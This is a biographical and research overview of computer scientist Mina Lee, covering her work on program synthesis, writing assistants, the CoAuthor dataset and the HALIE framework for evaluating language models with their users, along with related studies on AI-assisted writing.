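# Mina Lee: career and research on how people write and work with language models

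## Education, appointments, collaborators and honours

Mina Lee is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who studies how people write, read and think with AI. Most of her work concerns language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text a user gives them. Her research falls between natural language processing (NLP), which builds and tests programs that handle human language, and human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computer systems and how to design them. Lee earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering at Korea University (2012–16) and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford (2017–23). She then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research and became an assistant professor at Chicago in 2024.

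NLP researchers have mostly trained models on fixed datasets and scored them on fixed benchmarks, without involving users. In a 2022 *Research Statement*, Lee objected that this leaves developers unsure how a model will behave when a person works with it. Her central question was "How can we evaluate and develop models that can interact with humans?" By the time she finished her doctorate, she had added a broader question about how language models will affect the way people write and communicate.

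### From program synthesis to writing

Lee's first published research, at Korea University, was on program synthesis, the automatic writing of code from a description or from examples. In 2016 Lee, Sunbeom So and Hakjoo Oh presented AlphaRegex in *Synthesizing Regular Expressions from Examples for Introductory Automata Assignments*. The tool helps students learn regular expressions, which are compact patterns that describe sets of strings. In `(01)*` the asterisk means "repeat any number of times", so the pattern covers 01, 0101 and so on. The three researchers had noticed that undergraduates often did not know where to begin, and that those who finished a problem doubted their answers. A student gives AlphaRegex a few strings that the pattern must accept and a few that it must reject, and the tool returns the simplest expression that fits both lists.

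It does so by trying candidates in order of simplicity, which would be impractical without shortcuts. The search starts from a single gap. Each gap can be filled in seven ways, some of which open new gaps, so after $d$ rounds there can be as many as $7^{2^d-1}$ partial expressions, or about 4.7 trillion by the fourth round. The tool therefore tests each partial expression at its two extremes. It first fills the gaps with a pattern that accepts every string. If the result still misses a string on the "accept" list, no other filling can work, and the tool drops that branch. For instance, a 0 followed by a gap can never match the string 1. The tool then fills the gaps with a pattern that accepts nothing. If the result still accepts a string on the "reject" list, the tool drops that branch too. Neither test discards a real solution.

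AlphaRegex took an average of 6.7 seconds per problem on 25 problems, most of them from textbooks. One problem asked for all strings of 0s and 1s with exactly one pair of consecutive 0s. The students' most common answer was `1*(01)*1*001*(10)*1*`, and the tool found `(0?1)*00(10?)*`, where the question mark makes a symbol optional. The paper describes the students' version as correct but too long. But it misses some strings that the shorter expression accepts, such as 0110100, so the students had good reason for their doubts. The 25 problems tested only the tool, so the results are not evidence that students learn more by using it.

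Lee moved to Stanford in 2017 to work under Percy Liang, and continued working on code. During a 2018 internship at Facebook, she built a system that searched for functions in PyTorch, a programming library, using plain-language queries. She also wrote *SPoC* (2019), which her CV lists under 2018, with six others, including Sumith Kulal, Panupong Pasupat and Liang. The task is to turn pseudocode, an informal line-by-line description of a program, into C++ that passes a set of tests. For example, "read palabra" becomes `cin >> palabra;`. The dataset holds 18,356 programs for 677 problems, according to *A Comparative Study on Code Generation with Transformers* (2024), one of the later projects to use it. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (Zhong, Stern and Klein, 2020) beat the previous best result on the task by ten percentage points when a system could submit 100 candidate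 programs.

She turned to research on writing in 2019 with an autocomplete system, built with Tatsunori Hashimoto and Liang, that expands a few keywords into a sentence. The task still resembles program synthesis, since the system turns a short specification into a full text. But unlike the test suite that checks a synthesized program, the users of an autocomplete system change their habits as it improves.

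In a second project that year, she and Chris Donahue tested whether a model could fill in blanks in a text. Their prototype showed a short story with boxes around each word, each sentence and the whole document, and users could click any box to have the model replace its contents. Lee recalled in a 2023 interview, *On the subjectivity of human-language model interactions*, that her lab mates "had a ton of fun" with it, though nobody had designed it as a creative tool. She began to wonder how to measure fun or creativity. Then OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger language model, and companies built writing apps on it, promising users that they would write ten times faster. Lee saw little evidence for such promises, so she worked with Liang and Qian Yang to make CoAuthor, a dataset of recorded writing sessions.

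Her 2023 thesis, *Designing and evaluating language models for human interaction*, draws on these projects. It covers filling in blanks, then CoAuthor, and then HALIE, a framework for evaluating language models together with their users. Liang supervised it, and Yang and Michael Bernstein served on the committee.

### The Center for Research on Foundation Models

Lee did some of her most collaborative work at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which Liang also directed. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launched the centre in August 2021 with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks; GPT-3 is one example. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) explained that the engineers and computing power needed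 to train such models were mostly in industry, and that companies often kept their code and data private. The centre set out to develop open tools and sound methods so that a wider range of people could criticise and improve the models. It now also builds models for fields such as law and music and helps governments with AI policy, according to Stanford CRFM's *About Us*.

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a 200-page report that Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues wrote for the centre's launch. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished but serves as the common base for many other systems, which inherit its defects. Lee was one of 114 authors and co-wrote two sections.

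She, Donahue, Bernstein, Joon Sung Park, Siddharth Karamcheti and Dorsa Sadigh wrote the section on interaction. They used two terms from HCI, the "threshold", which is how hard it is to build an application at all, and the "ceiling", which is how good the best possible application is. Before foundation models, a designer who wanted to try out an AI feature had to collect data and train a model first, which made quick rounds of prototyping difficult. They argued that a model that takes instructions in ordinary language lowers the threshold, and that its ability to generate text and images raises the ceiling. But such models are also unpredictable, and the six authors noted that developers already had trouble getting GPT-3 to perform an intended task consistently.

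For users, they followed Douglas Engelbart's principle that software should augment people's abilities rather than replace them. They also asked how trust between people would change once a model writes their emails, and who would count as the author of the result. Lee has since run experiments on both authorship and disclosure. The section's most ambitious suggestion is that the line between developers and users may blur. An online community could describe its rules in plain language and have a model enforce them on its posts, though a faction might use the same power to silence other members. This was a forecast in 2021, based mainly on GPT-3's ability to sort texts from a written description of the categories.

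Lee wrote the section on economics with Zanele Munyikwa and Erik Brynjolfsson. They class foundation models with steam engines and electricity as a "general-purpose technology", which spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. They calculated that about 13% of US occupations have a primary task related to writing, and that the combined pay of those occupations is more than $675 billion a year. These figures measure how much paid work the models might affect, not how much faster or cheaper that work would become.

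Higher productivity would not benefit everyone, either. Technology lowers demand for workers when it does their tasks, but raises it when it makes them more useful or creates new tasks, as the aeroplane did by creating the job of airline pilot. Munyikwa, Lee and Brynjolfsson expected foundation models to augment people in many creative settings, because the models of the time still did poorly at open-ended writing on their own. That reason weakens as models improve, so the expectation needs other support. The section's third concern was that large companies owned most of the data and models. The authors thought open-source groups would probably remain well behind, which could concentrate income and decision-making among few people or companies. They treated none of these outcomes as fixed. Lee later ran randomised experiments with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that compared writing by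 people alone, by machines alone and by the two together.

In 2022–23 Lee led a benchmarking project at CRFM. According to her CV, she spent a year supervising five teams, 15 postdocs, doctoral students and master's students in all, as they designed tasks, built interfaces, and collected and analysed data. The project produced HALIE, which Lee and 17 co-authors, including Liang, Bernstein, Park and Rishi Bommasani, first posted in December 2022 as *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*.

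### Microsoft Research and Chicago

In her last year at Stanford, Lee worked with Yewon Kim and Sung-Ju Lee of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology on AI paraphrasing tools for people who write English as a second language. She spent 2023–24 in the Computational Social Science group at Microsoft Research. She later worked with Pia Kreijkes, Viktor Kewenig, Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and others on a randomised experiment on reading in secondary schools. She also co-wrote a 2024 paper about machines that "learn and think with people" with Katherine Collins, Joshua Tenenbaum, Thomas Griffiths and others.

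She holds a joint post at Chicago in computer science and the Data Science Institute, and teaches a graduate seminar on writing with AI. Her research group, AI & Me, lists two postdocs and four doctoral students. Its members build AI systems, test their effects through user studies, experiments and surveys, and turn the findings into teaching material. They believe that whether AI is good or bad depends on how it is designed and used. With Jingchao Fang, one of the postdocs, Lee has studied how writers decide whether to disclose using AI. With Grace Li, a doctoral student, she wrote a three-week course on language models for high schools. Yang, her co-author on CoAuthor, has continued to work with her, most recently on how writers' exchanges with AI can interfere with their own ideas.

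Lee has also helped to found and run three series of workshops, most of them at CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems and a leading HCI venue:

- **Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants (In2Writing)** met in 2022 at ACL, a leading NLP conference, and in 2023 at CHI. A writing assistant is a system that offers words, phrases or sentences to a person who is writing.
- **Human-centered Evaluation and Auditing of Language Models (HEAL)** met at CHI in 2024.
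- **Tools for Thought**, at CHI in 2025, dealt with how generative AI might protect or strengthen human thinking.

At the first In2Writing meeting, professional poets and musicians described strategies and preferences that, Lee wrote, were vastly different from those of crowd workers, the people paid for small online tasks who had supplied much of her data. She concluded that research on writing tools had to study professionals and long-term use.

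In 2017, she published a Korean guide to applying to US graduate schools. It sold more than 2,400 copies, and she later released it for free, according to her *Resources* page.

### Honours

Three of Lee's research prizes are for single papers. MIT Technology Review named her one of its Innovators Under 35 for Korea for her work on writing assistants as a whole, citing her autocomplete system, context-aware thesaurus and text editor with suggestions, as well as her efforts to measure how such tools change writing. Her University of Chicago profile lists the 2025 award from KOCSEA, the Korean Computer Scientists and Engineers Association in America, and her home page lists the 2026 prize.

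| Year | Honour | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | National Science and Engineering Scholarship, Korea Student Aid Foundation | Undergraduate study |
| 2016 | Best Paper, Generative Programming: Concepts and Experiences (GPCE) | AlphaRegex, with So and Oh |
| 2017 | Doctoral Study Abroad Scholarship, Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies | Doctoral study abroad |
| 2017 | School of Engineering Graduate Fellowship, Stanford | Doctoral study |
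| 2022 | Honorable Mention, CHI | CoAuthor, with Liang and Yang |
| 2022 | Innovators Under 35 Korea, MIT Technology Review | AI that supports productivity and creativity in writing |
| 2025 | Young Faculty Award, KOCSEA | Work as an early-career academic |
| 2026 | Best Paper, CHI | A paper with Alicia Liu and Xuechunzi Bai |

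## Writing tools and the CoAuthor dataset

Before CoAuthor, Lee and her colleagues at Stanford worked on three small writing tasks: expanding keywords into a sentence, filling a gap in a text, and replacing one word with a better one. They could score a system on each task against a known answer or a set of human judgements. CoAuthor records people writing whole stories and essays with GPT-3, and it has no correct answers to score against.

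### Keywords, blanks and synonyms

Most autocomplete systems predict the rest of a sentence from its opening words. This is inefficient when the opening carries little meaning, as in "I will be 10 minutes late". *Learning Autocomplete Systems as a Communication Game* (Lee, Hashimoto and Liang, 2019) presents a system that lets the user type only the important words, such as "10 minutes late", and returns the full sentence. The paper treats this as a cooperative game in which the user reduces a sentence to keywords and the system tries to recover the original.

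Fewer keywords save typing but leave more to guess. During training, a second model plays the user and chooses which words to keep, so nobody has to collect examples from real users. The researchers first tried adding up the two goals, brevity and accuracy, with a weight on one of them. Small changes to the weight, from 4.2 to 4.4 for instance, made the model keep every word or none. They had more success when they set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the error and looked for the fewest keywords within it:

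$$\min\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of keywords}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[-\log p(\text{sentence} \mid \text{keywords})] \le \varepsilon$$

The second term is large when the system gives the right sentence a low probability. After training on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, the system was 52% more accurate than one that kept words at random, when both kept about 77% of the words. The researchers then gave 100 crowd workers sentences to enter, and the workers judged that the system's first suggestion matched the meaning 81% of the time. Typing keywords took them 3.86 seconds on average, a third less than the 5.76 seconds for a full sentence. The paper's abstract gives the saving as nearly 50%, but that is roughly how much longer the full sentence took. These times don't include reading the suggestions and choosing one, which a real user would also have to do.

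The second project was about filling in missing text. An ordinary language model works from left to right, so it cannot use what comes after a blank. Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020), in *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, solved this by rearranging the training text without changing the model's design. They cut two pieces out of a sentence such as "She ate leftover pasta for lunch" and put them at the end, which gave "She ate ___ for ___" followed by "leftover pasta" and "lunch". The model can then produce the missing words, however many there are, after processing the text on both sides of each blank.

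To test the method, Lee and her coauthors replaced one sentence in a five-sentence story and asked people to find the machine's sentence. People failed 45% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from guessing. They failed 41% of the time when the sentence came from a model that saw only the text before the blank, but with 100 responses per model, the difference could be chance. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the original words, provides better evidence. On the stories, it fell from 18.3 to 15.6 when the model could use the text on both sides of the blank.

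The third project, *Swords* (2021), was a benchmark by Lee, Donahue and colleagues in which systems read a passage with one word marked and return a ranked list of substitutes. A thesaurus lists synonyms without regard to context, so for "amazing" in "I read an amazing paper today" it may offer "prodigious" as well as "fascinating". For the largest earlier benchmark, CoInCo, six people had thought of substitutes from memory, so it missed many words that do not come easily to mind, which are the ones a writer most needs help with. Lee and colleagues took candidates from CoInCo and a thesaurus, then asked up to ten people whether they would use each one if they were the author.

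The two methods gave different answers. Four people had proposed "kid" for "man" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", but none of the new judges would use it. Nobody had proposed "extraordinarily" for "very" in "It's very reassuring", but 80% of the judges accepted it. Swords offers 4.1 times as many substitutes per word as CoInCo, counting every one that at least one judge would use, and 1.8 times as many, counting only those that most judges would use.

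In 2021, the best systems, GPT-3 and the commercial tool Wordtune, scored 34.6 on a combined measure of precision and coverage that excluded suggestions that no one had judged. A new group of human judges scored 48.8, but the words that people had recalled from memory for CoInCo scored 34.1. A model could therefore already match what people come up with unaided, which is a reasonable test of whether it might help a writer.

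### How CoAuthor records a writing session

None of these scores could show why Lee's lab mates had enjoyed the fill-in-the-blank prototype so much, or whether GPT-3 would speed up writing as companies later promised. In *On the subjectivity of human-language model interactions*, she recalled wondering whether the model was intelligent or whether people were getting value from "just a glitch". She wanted to record what people did with such a model.

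Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) argue that interviewing a few writers about working with a language model gives rich detail, but that the findings may not hold for other people, tasks or versions of the model. They add that NLP datasets usually keep the finished text but not the process of writing it. For *CoAuthor*, they collected many writing sessions in full and published them so that others could apply their own definitions of good collaboration.

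A session starts with a prompt. The ten story prompts came from a Reddit forum, including one about what happened after the 92nd little pig built a house out of depleted uranium. The ten essay prompts came from *The New York Times* and include "Should College Athletes Be Paid?" The writer types in a plain text editor and can press the tab key at any time to get up to five possible next sentences from GPT-3. Choosing one adds it to the end of the text, where the writer can edit it. Continuing to type, clicking elsewhere or pressing escape dismisses them all.

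The software logs every keystroke, cursor movement and suggestion, along with the time and a snapshot of the text. Anyone can replay sessions on *What is CoAuthor?*, Stanford's website for the dataset. Lee later used the same kind of record to evaluate models in HALIE.

The researchers used GPT-3 without further training and varied only how random its suggestions were. At the low setting, it favours the most probable words. At the high setting, it chooses less probable words more often and avoids repeating itself. In one story, the little pig realises that his house will poison him. The low setting produced five suggestions that were all versions of a little hut or shed nearby, while the high setting had him live in the basement, build a big wall or move a couple of miles away.

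The writers were 63 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, all but one of them native English speakers. They received $2.50 a session and had to write for at least ten minutes.

| | Stories | Essays | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 830 | 615 | 1,445 |
| Writers | 58 | 49 | 63 |
| Average length in words | 446 | 380 | 418 |
| Requests for suggestions per session | 12.8 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| Requests that ended in acceptance | 75.7% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
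| Share of final text by the writer | 72.7% | 72.5% | 72.6% |

The acceptance rate means that writers usually found a usable sentence among as many as five. It does not measure how often they would have asked for help on their own, because they were instructed to collaborate with the system. Each person also contributed 23 sessions on average, so the dataset covers the habits of far fewer writers than it has sessions.

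### What the sessions showed

Lee and her co-authors compared the rates of spelling and grammar errors in three kinds of sentence from the finished texts. Sentences written by writers alone had 3.7 errors per 100 words, those by GPT-3 alone had 3.3, and those written by both had 3.2. The GPT-3 sentences had an advantage because a writer had already picked each one over its alternatives.

Lee and her colleagues measured vocabulary diversity by dividing the number of different two-word sequences in a sentence by its number of words. Mixed sentences, written partly by the writer and partly by GPT-3, averaged 0.923, against 0.884 for writers alone and 0.876 for GPT-3 alone. The researchers thought suggestions might have encouraged writers to use more varied language. The mixed sentences could also have scored higher because they were longer. A sentence of $n$ words contains only $n-1$ pairs,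 so even with no repetition it scores $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.875 for eight words and 0.923 for thirteen. The paper reports no correction for length.

To test whether GPT-3 contributed ideas, Lee and colleagues checked its suggestions for names of people, places and other things that had not yet appeared in the text. In stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced such a name, and writers used 20% of those names again later, so roughly one accepted suggestion in 40 supplied a name that the writer took up. The figures for essays were 7% and 14%. One writer who needed a name for a rich, sporty character was delighted to get "Chadwick". The researchers pointed out that counting names underestimates GPT-3's influence, because many ideas don't involve names.

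They also adapted two measures from research on pairs of language learners. Equality describes how evenly the writer and the model took turns. The software groups each unbroken run of typing into one block and counts each accepted suggestion as another. The score is

$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{|T - C|}{T + C}$$

where $T$ is the number of typing blocks and $C$ the number of suggestions chosen. With eight typing blocks and two accepted suggestions, it is $1 - |8-2|/10 = 0.4$. A score of 1 means equal numbers of turns, and 0 means that one side did everything. A block can be a single letter or a whole paragraph, so the score does not describe how much text each side wrote.

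Mutuality is the share of actions that involve the model. The published formula contains what looks like a slip, because it counts typing both as interaction and as working alone. A writer who only typed would then score 0.5, although the paper gives the score for such a session as 0. The accompanying text lists requests for suggestions where the formula has typing, so the intended version is almost certainly

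$$\text{mutuality} = \frac{I}{I + A}$$

Here $I$ counts requesting, browsing, reopening and choosing suggestions, and $A$ counts typing, deleting and dismissing suggestions. Suppose the writer in the example made three requests, chose a suggestion after two of them and dismissed the rest. Then $I$ is 5, $A$ is 9, and mutuality is about 0.36.

Both scores depended much more on the writer than on the prompt. One person averaged about 0.45 for equality and another less than 0.1. Greater randomness raised equality in essays from 0.22 to 0.29 but made no significant difference in stories. Some story writers worked more closely with the model when randomness was high, and others when it was low, so a single setting seems unlikely to be best for everyone.

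### Ownership and productivity

After each session, writers rated how much they felt the text was their own. This sense of ownership rose with the share of the text they had written, though the correlation was modest (0.3). Satisfaction barely changed with that share (the correlation was 0.1 for stories and 0.0 for essays). The correlation with ownership doesn't show whether accepting suggestions weakens that feeling or whether people who care less about a piece accept more suggestions.

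A later comparison in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) supports the first explanation. AI assistance lowered ownership ratings by about a point but made the work feel easier. Matching the suggestions to the writer's style made the drop in ownership smaller.

The evidence on productivity is weaker. Sessions with more accepted suggestions produced longer texts (a correlation of 0.48), but each accepted suggestion adds a sentence, so some of that link is automatic. Every session also included GPT-3, so there were no sessions without it for comparison. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that they were generating hypotheses from correlations and that further experiments would be needed to test them. Stanford HAI's news article *Meet CoAuthor, an Experiment in Human-AI Collaborative Writing* (2022) omitted this caveat and reported that language models had increased writers' productivity, which was close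 to the sort of claim that had prompted the project.

Experiments comparing writing with and without AI have since given mixed results on productivity. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write short pieces with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made participants in both countries more productive, and the Americans gained more. But in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), participants took about as long with AI as without it.

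### Do assisted texts grow more alike?

CoAuthor's vocabulary score measures how varied the words are within a text. It cannot show whether texts by different people become more alike when everyone uses the same model, because stories with rich vocabularies can still share a plot.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, used CoAuthor's editor and essay task but added essays written without a model, which CoAuthor lacked. They hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with GPT-3 and 100 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow requests better (instruction tuning). They reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much the wording overlapped between essays on the same topic. Average overlap was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT, and only the increase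 with InstructGPT was significant.

Both models wrote about a third of the text, so the amount of help does not explain the result. The similarity came from InstructGPT's sentences, while the parts people typed themselves stayed as varied as before. CoAuthor used the untuned GPT-3, so its stories and essays may well have avoided the effect, but it remains a concern for people using today's instruction-tuned assistants.

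Newer models can make writers' ideas more similar even when they only give advice. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed essays from 247 people, some of whom received short comments from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Essay quality rose, but the similarity of ideas between writers also rose, from 0.735 to 0.748. In a third group, which received comments from both models, each with a different role, similarity was 0.737. The difference between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), and people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. The researchers thank Lee in the paper for discussing the topic with them.

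Writing can also converge toward one group's style. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions led Indian participants to write more like Americans, and even to describe their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports no convergence in the essays of students who had access to AI. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), an analysis of 6,875 essays, found that AI improved their quality but made their structure more uniform. It also found that giving the same model different instructions could make the structures more varied instead.

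Many studies measure how similar texts are by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating how close the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed that with some embedding models the result depends heavily on text length. When they cut the same Reddit comments to 10 words and to 150 words, the longer versions appeared much more alike. On two Reddit forums and eight Stack Exchange sites, the apparent convergence after ChatGPT's release disappeared once they accounted for length.

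Results from randomised experiments are more robust. Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, and found that stories by people who had seen an AI-generated idea were still more alike than those by people who had not, under all three embedding models they tried. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a shared assistant can narrow the range of what a group of writers produces, but claims that writing across whole websites has converged since ChatGPT need more caution.

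### Augmenting writers

In the 2022 Stanford HAI article, Lee said language models are most useful when they augment people's writing skills rather than replace them. She called the model a "collaborator" that could help people write more expressively and faster. Lee could not test this with CoAuthor, because the dataset included no texts written by people alone or by GPT-3 alone.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since made that comparison in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* They divided story writing into planning, drafting, reviewing and revising, and passed each story along a chain, with a person or an AI handling each stage. The study included 427 stories and 333 participants. Independent readers rated the stories that AI wrote alone as more creative than those that people wrote alone, which suggests that a model doesn't need a human partner to write well. But the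 AI's stories were also more similar to one another.

Adding one person to an otherwise automated chain helped most at the planning stage. The stories were as creative as the AI's own and more varied, and they stayed more varied after the AI drafted and revised them. When a person made the revisions instead, the stories also became more varied, but readers found them less creative. These results support Lee's preference for augmentation, but for a different reason from the one she gave in 2022, because the person mainly helped by making the stories less alike. They also suggest a different division of labour from CoAuthor's, where people did most of the writing and the model offered the next sentence.

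## HALIE: evaluating language models with the people who use them

CoAuthor recorded people writing with a single model, so it could not show whether another model would have suited them better. Developers usually choose between models by comparing benchmark scores. Lee and her co-authors designed HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation) to test whether the model that scores best on its own also serves its users best. In the version published in 2023, they concluded that it does not always do so.

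### Systems and interaction traces

Benchmarks test a language model alone, without the rest of the system that people use. HALIE divides that system into the model, a user interface and the "system logic" that connects them. The system logic determines what text goes to the model, how random its output may be, and how much of that output appears on screen. Two products built on the same model can therefore perform differently. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) makes the same point about models that developers test directly but the public uses through a chatbot.

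HALIE describes the use of a system as a series of states and actions. The state $s_t$ is everything the system needs to keep track of at time $t$, mainly the text on the screen. An action $a_t$ is something the user does, such as pressing a key or clicking a button. A transition function then produces the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = \text{Transition}(s_t, a_t)$$

If the user only types, the function updates the text. If the user asks for the model's help, it builds a prompt from the current state, sends it to the model and displays the reply. The interaction trace is the full sequence $[(s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), \dots]$, which generalizes CoAuthor's keystroke log.

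One of the study's quiz questions was "Before Nixon resigned how many believed he should be removed from office?", with the options 79%, 98%, 33% and 57%. At the start, the state consists of the question, the options and two empty boxes, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Suppose a user types "Nixon approval rating after watergate" and clicks "generate". The system copies only those words into the prompt, so the model receives neither the question nor the options. If the reply doesn't help, the user might test an option by typing "Did 79 percent of people believe Nixon should have been removed from office?" The user then reads the new reply, selects an answer and clicks "next".

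A benchmark would score a single answer. The trace also contains two queries, the time they took and a change of approach. The user can also say afterwards whether the model helped.

HALIE sorts measures like these along three dimensions. They can assess the output or the process that led to it. The judgment can be first-person or third-party, which includes automatic scores. The criterion can be quality or preference, since people may admire a story without liking it. This gives eight combinations, and standard benchmarks cover only the first one in this table.

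| Target | Judgment | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Third-party | Quality | Accuracy of quiz answers |
| Output | Third-party | Preference | How interesting other people find a metaphor |
| Output | First-person | Quality | Whether a chatbot's replies are specific |
| Output | First-person | Preference | Satisfaction with the finished metaphors |
| Process | Third-party | Quality | Number of queries per quiz question |
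| Process | Third-party | Preference | Number of queries during a crossword |
| Process | First-person | Quality | How helpful the model was |
| Process | First-person | Preference | Enjoyment |

The categories are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Making many queries suggests wasted effort in a quiz but may be a sign of enjoyment in a crossword. The paper also lists ease of use under preference in one place and under quality in another. It reports no third-party ratings of how interesting the metaphors were, so its results cover only seven of the eight combinations.

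### Five tasks and four models

The researchers compared four models. TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Jumbo was the largest Jurassic-1 model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage had been tuned to follow instructions. Crowd workers in the United States used the models for five tasks and produced 1,015 traces.

| Task | What users did | Users | Team leaders |
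|---|---|---|---|
| Social dialogue | Chatted with a model about an everyday situation | 189 | Amelia Hardy |
| Question answering | Took a quiz, with a model's help on half the questions | 342 | Megha Srivastava |
| Crossword puzzles | Worked on a puzzle for 30 minutes with a model to consult | 350 | Megha Srivastava |
| Text summarisation | Corrected a model's summaries of ten news articles | 39 | Esin Durmus |
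| Metaphor generation | Wrote metaphorical sentences for ten minutes | 32 | Frieda Rong and Xiang Lisa Li |

Lee led the project, built the systems for the quiz, summary and metaphor tasks, and reproduced every team's analysis. The paper lists her as an author of four of the five task sections and Srivastava as the sole author of the fifth, on crosswords.

### Where scores and users disagreed

The clearest reversal came in the quiz's nutrition questions, where TextBabbage alone was the least accurate of the four models, but its users tied with TextDavinci users for the best score. On US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone and Jumbo worst, yet people using Jumbo outscored people using Davinci. The researchers suggested that a model may retrieve useful information even when it cannot answer the question itself.

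But each subject had only six questions, and such reversals were in the minority. Over the whole quiz, people who consulted TextDavinci answered 69% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for Jumbo, 52% for TextBabbage and 48% for Davinci. They also needed the fewest queries, averaging 1.78 per question, compared with 2.66 for people using Davinci.

The paper's appendix casts doubt on TextDavinci's lead. A regression estimated that TextDavinci's users did better than Davinci's even on questions they answered without AI (54% against 46%), and the authors suspected that the groups differed to begin with. The gap more likely comes from the regression itself. It gives all four models the same eight-point benefit, so it seems to have assumed that they helped users equally and attributed the rest of TextDavinci's advantage to its users.

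The paper's other figures support this reading. TextDavinci's users got 58% of all questions right. They consulted it on a little under half of the questions and got 69% of those right, which implies that they got about 49% right on the rest. The same calculation gives about 50% for the other three groups, so TextDavinci's lead in the quiz looks genuine.

In the crosswords, users misjudged how much the models helped. They rated TextDavinci 3.14 out of 5 for helpfulness and no other model above 2.27, but TextDavinci led to significantly higher letter accuracy on only one of the five puzzles. People using either of the instruction-tuned models did worse on another puzzle. TextDavinci's users had the highest average accuracy, at 63% of letters, but the difference was significant only when compared with TextBabbage's users, who averaged 47%.

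The researchers' explanation is that fluent errors are convincing. When asked which vice president had resigned, TextDavinci named Richard Nixon, who resigned as president. TextBabbage named the United States as the winner of the 2018 World Cup. The problem persists with newer models and expert users. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on dermatology questions without telling them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall but led them to rely on it when they should not have.

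Outside raters judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries to be consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. Users still changed TextBabbage's summaries the most, by 16.3 words on average compared with 12.4 for TextDavinci's, and found TextDavinci more helpful. TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles, which kept its summaries accurate but did not make them good starting points.

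The paper presents this as a disagreement between third-party and first-person judgments. But users also rated TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent (75%, against 56% for TextDavinci's), so the two groups agreed about consistency. The result instead shows that consistency is a poor guide to how much editing a summary will need.

The dialogue result is weaker. Davinci scored lower than TextDavinci on fluency, good sense, interest and "humanness", which covered empathy and social understanding. It led only on specificity, with users finding 92% of its replies specific to what they had said, compared with 83% of TextDavinci's. When a user mentioned having a cat, Davinci's sample replies ranged from "What kind of cat?" to "This sentence is false", while all five of TextDavinci's asked for the cat's name.

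Users were equally inclined to continue talking to TextDavinci and Davinci, and the researchers suggested that Davinci's specific replies made up for its other faults. However, all four models scored between 87% and 91% on this measure, the share of replies that did not discourage users from continuing. When the researchers asked users directly whether they would talk to the chatbot again, TextDavinci averaged 4.09 out of 5 and Davinci averaged 3.80.

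The metaphor task was too small to support many firm conclusions. Davinci's users accepted 71% of its suggestions, significantly more than the 51% for TextDavinci, and spent less time on each sentence. None of the differences in ratings, by users or outsiders, was statistically significant, though Davinci's users were the most willing to use the system again and TextDavinci's users were the most satisfied with their sentences.

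The traces also recorded how people adapt to a model, which a fixed prompt cannot show. In the quiz, users gradually asked fewer direct questions and more often included the answer options. Some Davinci users found it worked better to type the beginning of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", and let the model finish it. Crossword users moved towards short keywords, like the clues themselves. Even harmless keywords sometimes led the model to produce offensive text.

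### Have chat models closed the gap?

Lee and her co-authors acknowledged that crowd workers have different incentives from people who choose to use a tool. They gave each task one interface and one simple prompt to compare the models fairly, but another design might have changed the results. The sessions were also short, and long-term use might differ. They noted that the four models were already out of date and that developers had since begun to build models for chat. Lee and her co-authors guessed that this change had partly closed the gap between benchmark scores and performance with users.

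*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which builds directly on HALIE's quiz, is the best test of that guess. It used 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, compared with HALIE's 30, and collected 7,336 conversations with two chat models. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. The difference shrank to nine points when people used the models, and to five when they had first tried the question themselves. GPT-4o still led on average, so the benchmark ranked the two models correctly but greatly exaggerated how much the choice between them mattered.

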